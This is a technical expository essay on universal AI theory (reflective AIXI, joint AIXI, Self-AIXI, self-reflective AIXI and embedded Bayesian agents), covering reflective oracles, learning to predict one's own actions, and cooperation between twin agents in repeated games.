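To act, an agent also has to compare the values of its actions. In an example from *Reflective Oracles*, action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15. On a scale where \$20 has a utility of 1, the payments are worth 1 and 0.75. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

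$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375$$

where $u(a)$ is the utility of action $a$. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, gets the answer 0, and takes action 0. Reflective AIXI chooses in the same way, with expected future rewards in place of the payments. If two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle chooses at random. The agent never has to determine whether there is a tie, which was one of the things that made AIXI so hard to compute.

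Reflective AIXI can therefore consider worlds that contain its equals. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If two ordinary programs tried to simulate each other, neither would finish. Reflective agents consult the oracle instead. If one player favored either side, the other would respond with a definite choice, and the first would then have reason to switch. The only consistent outcome is that each chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium when they know the game and each other's programs. Unlike classical game theory, their model needs no separate list of players, because an opponent is part of the world.

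In the debate over Bensinger's essay, V_V had granted that the subroutine AGENT, which takes over from AIXI in some of AIXI's hypotheses, could only approximate AIXI. The repair removes this obstacle, because AGENT can be an exact copy in reflective AIXI's hypothesis class. How much weight the agent would give that hypothesis is a separate question.

### Approximating the oracle

The original proof showed that reflective oracles exist but not how to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure whose estimates converge to a reflective oracle. It lists all possible questions and, at stage $k$, assigns each of the first $k$ questions a probability of a yes answer, in multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the machines in those questions for $k$ steps to look for inconsistencies. If it finds none, it moves to stage $k+1$. If every way of continuing leads to an inconsistency, it goes back and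 changes an earlier assignment. Each stage has only finitely many possible assignments, and the existence proof guarantees that at least one series of them can continue forever. The procedure therefore returns to any given stage only finitely often, so the assignment at each stage eventually stops changing.

This makes both the oracle and the reflective agent's optimal policy limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI "perhaps underappreciated" for this reason, since nobody has shown the same for the exact version of ordinary AIXI. But ordinary AIXI can also be limit-computable if its actions only have to be nearly optimal, which reduces the advantage. In either case, a user can't tell from the theory when the estimates are close to the right answer.

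### Learning to play against equals

Leike and colleagues proved that the reflective class contains the mixture of all its own environments and an optimal policy for that mixture. A reflective agent's prior therefore gives some weight to worlds in which other agents reason exactly as it does. The class also contains every computable strategy, so the result solves the grain of truth problem for a far larger class than the one in the prisoner's dilemma example.

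The 2016 paper concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies when the players know which game they are repeating. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the paper had not fully proved this, and they supplied the missing proof in a longer version, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In matching pennies, for example, players who care mostly about the next few rounds will come close to playing heads and tails with equal probability, even though they start out uncertain about each other's strategies.

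That is surprising, because a player who maximizes expected reward has a reason to randomize only when both choices have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the rewards almost always break such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can fill in the missing probabilities of machines that never stop so that the two values are equal. The theorem is sound, but it relies on very convenient coordination between the players' beliefs.

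A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But each has a prior under which any departure from its routine would likely bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries anything else. Leike and Hutter had earlier used priors of this kind to make AIXI follow almost any policy.

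The remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore enough to overcome a bad prior. In any computable game, if every player does this, the probability that each one's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response approaches 1, even if the players do not at first know they have opponents. The 2016 paper stated this result, and the 2025 paper gives more complete proofs.

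The result does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The result also does not prevent an agent from dropping an anvil on itself. It compares the agent's policy with the best one available from its current situation, and every policy is equally good for a robot that has destroyed itself. A Thompson sampler may draw a hypothesis under which dropping the anvil yields high reward, and act on it.

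### What the repair leaves unsolved

Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems must be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. Wyeth and Hutter call the lack of computational limits the model's main weakness. They also think it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement.

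The theory also gives no reason to prefer one reflective oracle to another. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must choose a side of the road. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to keep left, for both to keep right, or for both to choose at random with equal chances. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that every equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If the drivers used different oracles, one might keep left and the other right, and they would crash even though each had reasoned perfectly by their own oracle. The theorems exclude this by assuming that all players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

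Reflective AIXI still plans from outside its model of the environment, which is its most important limitation for the dispute about dualism. Leike and colleagues specify that actions are "only *contextual*, and not part of the environment distribution", and the formula keeps AIXI's assumption that nothing overwrites the policy.

The cleaning robot in the radioactive room would therefore make the same mistake if it ran reflective AIXI. Its hypothesis class now includes one that simulates the robot exactly, including the agent's program and the radiation that corrupts its choices. But this hypothesis gives each shift's outcome a probability of 1/2, because the radiation is random, while the hypothesis of reliable control still gives it a probability of 1. After ten shifts, the weight of the false hypothesis relative to the true one has grown by a factor of 1,024.

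*Reflective Oracles* comes closer to an embedded agent, because its world program contains the agent's program. However, it assumes that someone has already specified what would happen if the agent's output were different, which presupposes an answer to Soares's question about what a deterministic machine "could have done". It also doesn't address the robot's problem of learning from corrupted actions. To learn from them, the agent would have to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle makes it possible to define such an agent consistently.

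## Universal agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its own actions is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including the actions, instead of treating the actions as free inputs. This is possible because Solomonoff induction can continue any sequence of symbols, and it requires no oracle. Wyeth thought this was a brilliant solution when first starting to work with Hutter. Other researchers usually assumed that it would fail, but Wyeth could find no solid proof of this, and the two investigated it in 2025.

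### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its beliefs are a single mixture over complete histories:

$$\xi_U(ae_{1:t})=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(ae_{1:t})$$

Here $ae_{1:t}$ is the sequence $a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t$. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ gives a probability to the actions as well as the percepts, and $w_i$ is its initial weight. To choose an action, the agent needs the probability of the next percept if it takes that action, which is

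$$\xi_U(e_t\mid ae_{<t}\,a_t)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ae_{<t}\,a_t)}{\xi_U(ae_{<t}\,a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t\mid ae_{<t}\,a_t)$$

The fraction is the current weight of hypothesis $i$. It grows when the hypothesis assigned high probability to the agent's actions, whereas AIXI's weights depend only on how well a hypothesis predicted the percepts.

The cleaning robot spent ten training shifts in the radioactive room and smashed equipment in five of them. This moved AIXI's odds by a factor of 32 towards the false hypothesis of reliable control. Joint AIXI, by contrast, can compare the hypothesis that the robot works carefully 99% of the time with the hypothesis that the room makes it smash things half the time. The first gives the ten actions a probability of about $10^{-10}$ and the second about $10^{-3}$, so the odds move by a factor of about ten million towards the truth.

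Joint AIXI also updates on an action that it is only considering. If the robot were in a clean room and considered smashing something, it would treat the smashing as evidence that this room is radioactive too. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause.

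But joint AIXI makes little use of what it learns about itself. It puts its predictions into AIXI's expectimax formula, which still contains a "max" for every later step. When the robot chooses a room, it plans to work carefully afterwards, so it expects a reward of 1 from the radioactive room and goes back in.

### A world that copies the agent's actions

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI's learning in one of the simplest possible environments, whose rule a person would see within a few steps. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, observes nothing, and always receives a reward equal to its action.

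They proved that some infinite sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from learning it. The proof adapts a theorem from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. Along this sequence, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the correct percept falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. If that number is 0.9, then after this has happened 50 times the mixture's probability for the whole run of percepts is at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, and it keeps falling towards 0.

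AIXI's mixture can't fail this way because it contains the copying rule as a separate hypothesis. If the rule's program is 10 bits long, the mixture assigns the percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024, whatever the actions. One mixture dominates another if its probabilities never fall below some fixed fraction of the other's. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint one either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

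They also found that normalization, which removes the missing probability, is a partial remedy. With a normalized joint mixture, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, for any sequence of actions, as long as the percepts never end.

Together, the two theorems show that the original mixture fails in the copying environment because it gives too much probability to the sequence ending. Normalization only redistributes the missing probability, so the original mixture can't be persistently giving the wrong percept a high probability. For example, it might give the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, with 0.39 missing. Normalization raises the 0.6 to about 0.98.

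A hypothesis that combines the copying rule with random actions gives any particular sequence of ten actions a probability of only 1/1,024. A program that prints those ten actions with their percepts and then stops gives them a probability of 1, so it can outweigh the first hypothesis even if it is nine bits longer. The next percept refutes that program, but carefully chosen actions can repeatedly make similar programs dominant. If missing probability stands for the chance of death, joint AIXI would keep expecting to die in a world that only copies its actions. Normalization fixes this, but it also removes any real information about death.

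The remedy may not extend to environments that involve chance, such as the radioactive room. Wyeth and Hutter think this unlikely but leave it as an open problem.

Another repair is to turn each joint hypothesis into an environment and then mix the environments, instead of mixing the joint hypotheses first and then extracting predictions of percepts. The weights then depend only on the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that this mixture dominates both the joint mixture and AIXI's, so it can't fail in the copying environment as the joint mixture does. However, the robot's smashing would no longer count directly for or against a hypothesis, although past actions could still serve as evidence within a single hypothesis.

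### Would joint AIXI choose the fatal sequence?

The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions to defeat learning. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because joint AIXI's hypothesis class excludes its own policy, which is too hard to compute, and because they could not find a useful guarantee about its actions. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence.

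The copying environment gives some reason to think it would not. Reward equals action there, so the best policy is to choose 1 every time. The history would then be an endless sequence of ones, which Solomonoff induction learns easily, whereas the harmful sequence is uncomputable. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would settle on the sequence of ones, but the theorem doesn't rule this out.

The results therefore show that the direct repair lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, but they don't show that the repair fails. AIXI has this guarantee because its mixture learns to predict the percepts of any environment in its class, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to build a special mixture over environments.

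### Self-AIXI

Another agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own actions for efficiency. AIXI searches through every possible future before each action, then searches again when the next percept arrives. Practical systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program, avoid some of this work by training a model to predict the moves that their search selects. Self-AIXI, introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), replaces the search entirely with learning.

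Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is a mixture $\xi$ over environments, as in AIXI. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which predicts the agent's next action. The agent updates $\xi$ on its percepts and $\zeta$ on its actions. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. There is one "max", for the present action, and everything later is a prediction.

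Each choice is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as what $\zeta$ predicted it would do. The agent then adds the choice to its history and updates $\zeta$ to predict such choices, so its next estimate starts from a better prediction. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

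Self-AIXI was not meant as a theory of embedded agents, and its usefulness for understanding embeddedness is limited because it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's initial beliefs about the two are independent, and it plans its whole future optimally, its predictions of its own actions do not affect what it does. Self-AIXI's predictions do affect its actions, because it plans only one step ahead.

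Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under two conditions, one of which is that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They gave no interesting example of such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues later used a reflective oracle to provide one.

The other condition concerns actions that the agent does not take. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the agent's shortfall after history $h$, meaning the difference between the best possible value and the value of its own behaviour. Catt and colleagues call a policy sensible off-policy if, from some time onwards,

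$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The left side is the expected shortfall after the action that makes it largest. The right side uses the actions the agent actually takes. The discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward for each step of delay, determines how much larger the left side may be. The condition is stricter for more patient agents: the left side may be up to about 11% larger when $\gamma = 0.9$, but only about 1% larger when $\gamma = 0.99$.

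Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth called the condition inscrutable and objected that it "essentially assumes the conclusion".

The published definition of Self-AIXI also has a flaw, because its formula doesn't update the agent's beliefs about its own policy on the action it is considering. Wyeth and colleagues think this was probably unintended, because it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Taken literally, the formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. In their corrected version, an agent that considers an unusual action also considers what sort of agent would take it.

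### Self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025, Wyeth combined joint AIXI's single mixture with Self-AIXI's one-step planning and added a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under a joint mixture of all machines that use the oracle. The oracle removes the problem behind the adversarial theorem, because the agent's policy is itself a machine that uses the oracle. If the environment is one too, the true history comes from a hypothesis in the mixture. Standard theorems then imply that the agent learns to predict both its actions and its percepts along the history it experiences.

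With the same oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent has one joint mixture or two separate ones. Write $\xi_O$ for the joint mixture and $\xi^{\zeta}$ for the distribution over histories that results from combining an environment mixture $\xi$ with a policy mixture $\zeta$. Wyeth argues that there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ for which

$$c\,\xi^{\zeta}\;\le\;\xi_O\;\le\;C\,\xi^{\zeta}$$

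A single machine with the oracle can combine the two separate mixtures, so the joint class contains $\xi^{\zeta}$, which gives the left side. For the right side, a machine with the oracle can compute $\xi_O$'s predictions of the next action and of the next percept separately, so the policy class contains the action predictions and the environment class contains the percept predictions. If each has an initial weight of 1/1,000, $\xi^{\zeta}$ gives every history at least a millionth of the probability that $\xi_O$ gives it. About 20 bits of evidence can overcome that difference.

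In Wyeth's words, self-reflective AIXI "can learn that it isn't" an embedded agent, and Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is one. This is possible even with separate beliefs because an environment hypothesis may depend on the whole history. For example, a hypothesis about the radioactive room can use the robot's past smashing to predict the next percept. The two designs therefore differ in the beliefs the agent starts with, but it can eventually reach the same beliefs under either. There is no such result without the oracle, and in the copying environment the joint mixture can fall behind.

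Self-reflective AIXI also deals with most action corruption without reconstructing its past choices. Wyeth considers a fault that leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring, so that the agent sees the results of each. If machines with the oracle can compute the fault, the policy and the environment, the agent's estimates approach the true value of each action, including the effects of later corruption. The remaining weakness is a fault that always swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI would learn to choose one when it wants the other, but self-reflective AIXI selects the action it wants carried out. Wyeth finds this weakness acceptable because a decision theory is supposed to identify the best action for an agent that has control.

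### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later choices can be wrong about them. Wyeth gives an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It would rather stay than drown, but it is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could swim across or let itself sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI plans both steps, so it assumes it will choose to swim and values the jump at 1. A one-step planner has to predict what it will do in the water. If it gives swimming a probability of only 0.4, it values the jump at 0.4 and stays on the shore. Once in the water it would swim, because that would be the better choice, but it never jumps and so never learns that it would.

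The robot has the opposite problem. Its doubt about its later behaviour is justified, and planning both steps leads it to ignore that doubt:

| | Value of jumping (staying is worth 0.5) | Value of the radioactive room (the clean one is worth 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses the next action and predicts the one after it | 0.4, so it wrongly stays | 0.5, so it rightly avoids the room |
| Agent plans both actions | 1, so it rightly jumps | 1, so it wrongly enters the room |

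Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is inherent. A designer could make the swimmer trust itself by having it plan ahead, but the swimmer then couldn't account for possible interference with its later actions.

The islands also show how the condition in the Self-AIXI proof can fail. The condition concerns the shortfall, which is the gap between the best value and the value the agent expects from its own predicted behaviour. After a jump, the best value is 1 and the agent expects 0.4, so the shortfall is 0.6. After staying, it is at most 0.5. The shortfall after a jump is therefore at least 20% larger, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the condition allows it to be only about 11% larger.

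Meulemans and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can occur, disproving the conjecture of Catt and colleagues. Their agents plan a fixed $k$ steps ahead and can choose "up" or "down". The proof constructs a universal machine under which the agent is almost certain of the true environment but almost certain that it will choose "up", even after choosing "down" $k$ times in a row. The agent therefore sees no value in any plan that pays off only after a longer run of "down". The theorem covers agents with separate or joint beliefs and with any oracle, so it applies to both self-reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI. As with the priors that can make AIXI follow almost any policy, the failure depends on an unlucky choice of universal machine. The cases are artificial, but they count against the conjecture because it was about all reasonable classes, and the class here is the standard universal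 one.

They also found a way to avoid the failure without the disputed condition. If the number of steps the agent plans grows without limit and its calculations become ever more exact, it eventually acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs. But this moves the agent from the first row of the table to the second, because the further ahead it plans, the more of its later actions it assumes it will control. A robot that plans just two steps already goes back into the radioactive room.

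### The broken self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to keep one-step planning and give the agent confidence in itself through its beliefs. The proposed theorem concerns a deterministic environment $\mu$ and the agent's own policy $\pi_S$. It states that for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that, if

$$\xi_O\ge(1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}$$

then the agent's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The inequality means that the agent gives a probability of at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that it is in $\mu$ and will keep choosing by its own rule. It need not believe beforehand that its choices are good. Nor would its self-trust be dogmatic, since it could still learn from experience that something was interfering with its actions.

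The idea works when the agent's predictions of itself are exactly right in every situation, including those it never enters. The swimmer would then know that it would swim once it was in the water, value the jump at 1, and jump. According to Wyeth, MIRI's construction of reflective AIXI implicitly relies on the same reasoning. The theorem was meant to extend this reasoning to agents whose predictions are only nearly right.

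Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof treats the agent's estimates for actions outside its policy as nearly correct, but they can be too low even when the agent has strong self-trust. In the islands example, suppose the agent's rule is to stay. It is 99.9% sure that it will follow this rule in the true environment, and almost all the remaining 0.1% is on a hypothesis that it will jump and sink. To evaluate the jump, the agent assumes that it jumps. This rules out the 99.9% hypothesis, which gives jumping a probability of 0, so the agent expects to drown. It therefore stays, just as the 99.9% hypothesis predicted, and it would do the same if it were 99.9999% sure.

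A similar difficulty could arise if the agent read its own source code and became certain of its next decision. To compare that decision with the alternatives, it would have to condition on actions it knew it would not take. Wyeth points out that the mixture never gives a finite history a probability of exactly 0, so the calculation never divides by zero. But the estimates for the rejected actions would depend on hypotheses the agent considers almost impossible. How it would behave in that case is an open problem.

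Wyeth does not think the theorem is true as stated but suggests that special "cooperative" oracles might repair it. The note was still in place in May 2026, and none of Wyeth's LessWrong posts from then until mid-August 2026 has a title announcing a repair.

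## Embedded Bayesian agents that meet agents like themselves

An agent that predicts its own actions can use what it learns about itself to predict other agents that resemble it. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google and including Hutter, built a theory of universal agents around this idea. Like joint AIXI, their agents have a single set of beliefs about actions and percepts together, but their hypothesis class includes the agent's own policy, which joint AIXI's leaves out.

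### Universes instead of environments

AIXI's hypotheses are environments that take its actions as inputs. In the new theory, a hypothesis is a universe, written $\lambda$, which produces the actions as well as the percepts. One program writes the whole history on a single tape, alternating actions and percepts. The program describes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, including how the agents learn.

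The agent mixes these universes into a single distribution $\rho$. Like joint AIXI, it updates the weight $w$ of each universe on the actions it takes as well as the percepts it receives.

Meulemans and colleagues call an agent with such beliefs an embedded Bayesian agent. Its embedded best response is the policy that earns the highest expected reward when $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ predicts the percepts. When the agent considers an action, it also shifts weight between universes, so the theory, like joint AIXI, is a form of evidential decision theory. A causal version would update the weights only on percepts.

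This approach avoids Soares's question about what a deterministic machine "could have done". The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know which policy it is running, and several actions are consistent with what it knows. It works out which universes it would probably be in if it took each action. It therefore acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in.

### Functional similarity

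Two agents are functionally similar if the way one of them decides is evidence about how the other does. Copies of one AI model are similar because they have the same origin, and unrelated agents may become similar by finding the same solution to a problem. For a universe $\lambda$ that combines a policy $\pi$ with an environment $\nu$, the degree of similarity is

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

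where $w(\pi)$ is the total prior weight of all universes with that policy, and $w(\nu)$ is the total for that environment.

Suppose two robots share a room, and each runs either program A or program B. The first robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to both running A, 0.4 to both running B, and 0.1 to each mixed case. Each program has a total probability of 0.5 for each robot, so $S$ is about 0.7 when the programs match and −1.3 when they differ. If the first robot observes itself doing something that only A would do, its probability that the other robot runs A rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

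If $S$ is 0 for every universe, the agent has the same best response as a dualist agent, so any difference in behaviour comes from the correlation in the prior. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent with correlated beliefs predicts at least as well as one with separate beliefs, on average over the universes in the prior, though it can learn more slowly in universes where the agents are less alike than it expected.

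### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose the agent's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

A dualist agent that models the other player as a separate part of the world treats the other's move as fixed, though unknown. If the other cooperates with probability $c$, cooperating yields $3c$ on average and defecting yields $5c+(1-c)=1+4c$, so defecting is always better, by $1+c$. Both twins reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

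An embedded agent treats its own move as evidence about the other's. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the other acting as it does, whichever move it makes. Cooperating yields $3p$, and defecting yields $p+5(1-p)=5-4p$. Cooperation is better when

$$3p>5-4p,\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac57$$

or about 71%. If program A always cooperates and program B always defects, the robot in the earlier example has $p=0.8$. It expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates.

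The agent need not be this confident that the other is a copy. If it assigns probability $q$ to the other being an exact copy and otherwise expects a coin flip, then $p=q+(1-q)/2$, which exceeds 5/7 when $q$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

Causal decision theorists object that the agent's move has no effect on its twin, so defecting gives the agent a better result whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this objection treats the agent's choice as an intervention from outside the universe, when it is a process within it. An agent that ignores what its choice reveals will make worse predictions, which is a good reason to use that evidence for prediction. But this doesn't settle whether an agent should choose an action because that action is evidence of a good outcome.

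*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) makes the opposite choice and treats actions as interventions rather than evidence. Its agent samples actions from its own predictions instead of maximizing reward. A reward maximizer with the same update rule would treat its present move as unrelated to its twin's and would defect.

### Learning that the other player is a twin

Meulemans and colleagues also consider identical agents that play repeatedly without knowing they are identical. Each agent cares only about the present round, so fear of retaliation can't explain any cooperation. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy and probability $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution as its own. Both break ties the same way, so their moves always match.

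Suppose $\alpha$ is 1/10 and an independent player is equally likely to make either move in any round. The odds that the other agent is a copy start at 1 to 9, and every matching round doubles them. Both agents defect at first. After three rounds the odds are 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%. This is above the 43% that cooperation requires, so both cooperate from the fourth round on.

A run of mutual defection is weaker evidence that the opponent is a copy if many independent players would also keep defecting. Let $m$ be the prior probability of a policy that defects forever against a defector. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents eventually cooperate if $\alpha>m/(1+m)$ and otherwise defect forever. If $m$ is 1/4, for example, they cooperate only if $\alpha$ exceeds 1/5.

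### Why a simplicity prior favours similar agents

A universe with two copies of an agent is simpler than one with two different agents of the same complexity. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two different ones may take 2,000, while two copies take 1,000 plus a short instruction to use the program twice. Sharing only some subroutines can also shorten the joint description of an agent and its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any universal machine, the Solomonoff prior includes combinations of policy and environment in which the two are arbitrarily similar.

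The shorter description of twins gives less support for a large $\alpha$ than they think. A universe with a copy has far more weight than a universe with any particular different agent, but there are a great many different agents. If the instruction to reuse the program takes 10 bits, the copy hypothesis is only guaranteed to have about a thousandth of the combined weight of the alternatives. "Always defect" is also a very short program. If it takes 8 bits, $m$ is at least 1/256, and an $\alpha$ of about 1/1,000 would be too small for the twins ever to cooperate. These lengths depend on the universal machine, so simplicity alone doesn't determine whether twins cooperate.

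### Two kinds of embedded equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other players' strategies as fixed. An embedded agent may expect similar agents to change their strategies when it changes its own, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new equilibria.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the course of play. The agents may still disagree, or be wrong, about what would follow from actions they never take.

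Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on these untested beliefs. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that both players will cooperate. If it assigns the remaining 0.1% to both defecting, it expects only 1 from defecting, so it cooperates and gets 3. If it assigns the 0.1% to defecting alone, it expects 5 from defecting, so it defects. Wyeth's self-trust theorem failed because of the same dependence on hypotheses the agent considers almost impossible. At an exact equilibrium the 0.1% becomes 0, and the definition uses the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which it shrinks towards 0.

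An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom. All the agents share one distribution that specifies how their policies are related, for example because they are copies or genetic relatives. Each agent uses this distribution to work out what the others would do if it took an action it never takes. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if the players are unrelated under the shared distribution.

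### What the agents converge to

The main convergence theorem assumes that:

- the agents repeat a game forever, see all the moves and know their own payoffs;
- each agent's mixture has a grain of truth;
- each mixture gives every possible history some probability;
- each agent follows its embedded best response exactly.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any margin $\varepsilon$, there is a time after which, with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, allowing for errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in their beliefs. If all the agents have the same mixture, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The theorem doesn't imply that twins cooperate, since permanent defection can satisfy it too.

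Ensuring that the prior contains a grain of truth is harder for an embedded agent than for a dualist one, because the true universe contains the agent's own policy. Changing the prior can change that policy, and therefore the universe that the prior has to include.

The guarantee is weaker when agents can't see everything or don't know how rewards arise. They then converge to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium, in which their private histories act as private signals. But Meulemans and colleagues also prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. As in the matching pennies game described earlier, a bad prior can keep an agent in its routine. Embedded agents can also get stuck because they may treat any departure from the routine as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

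### The reflective universal inductor

These theorems assume a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues give two ways to provide one for a class that includes every computable universe. One uses the reflective oracles described earlier, and the other is a new method they call the reflective universal inductor.

The inductor is the mixture $\rho$ together with an oracle that reports whether $\rho$ gives the next bit a probability above a given fraction. The programs in the mixture may consult this oracle, so $\rho$ can predict agents that use $\rho$ to predict one another. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists, though there may be more than one.

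Programs that run forever leave some probability missing. A reflective oracle redistributes this probability, but the new inductor leaves it missing, as Solomonoff induction does. The agent can therefore still predict that its history will end. The theory assigns the missing probability to a special symbol, which means that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist.

The inductor also has disadvantages. All agents must use the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle allows different ones. Each program must also limit in advance how many questions it will ask before writing its next bit, so the agents can't plan exactly over an infinite future, though they can plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes. Both constructions require all agents to share one oracle, which makes their beliefs largely consistent before they meet.

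### Could a dualist agent cooperate with its twin?

Dualist and embedded agents differ less outside simple repeated games. AIXI's hypothesis class includes an environment that copies AIXI's move and reports it as the other player's, so AIXI does not have to treat the other player's move as fixed. Meulemans and colleagues show that a dualist agent with enough prior weight on such an environment also learns to cooperate with its twin. In the general setting, the two kinds of agent have the same possible subjective equilibria.

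The dualist agent cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes the other agent's move. Meulemans and colleagues think it is hard to justify giving this belief much prior weight. But the rule "the other agent copies my move" is short, and AIXI's prior gives more weight to shorter programs.

A better reason to prefer the embedded account is that it applies to new situations. Suppose the twins have always played the same game, and one twin now faces a different game. The copying rule predicts only that their moves will match. An agent that knows it has a twin can instead predict the twin's move by considering what it would do in the twin's place.

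### Which complaints the theory meets

The theory addresses two of the original complaints about AIXI. Its agents predict and learn from their own behaviour, and their hypotheses include worlds with agents as powerful as themselves. Genewein and colleagues had good reason to say it repairs these defects.

Meulemans and colleagues explicitly exclude interference, whether an agent modifies its own policy or its environment does. Their convergence theorem assumes that the agent always carries out its best response. The agent also calculates that response without using its predictions of its own later actions, so the cleaning robot would still plan to behave properly in the radioactive room.

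The channel is also still fixed, since every history alternates between an action and a percept. A universe can contain Soares's Omega, and the agent can learn to predict that Omega will refuse to trade. But the agent chooses only its actions, not the contents of its program registers.

The theory also places no limit on computation. Its agents are incomputable, and thinking uses none of their resources. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations, such as neural networks, to lack an exact grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

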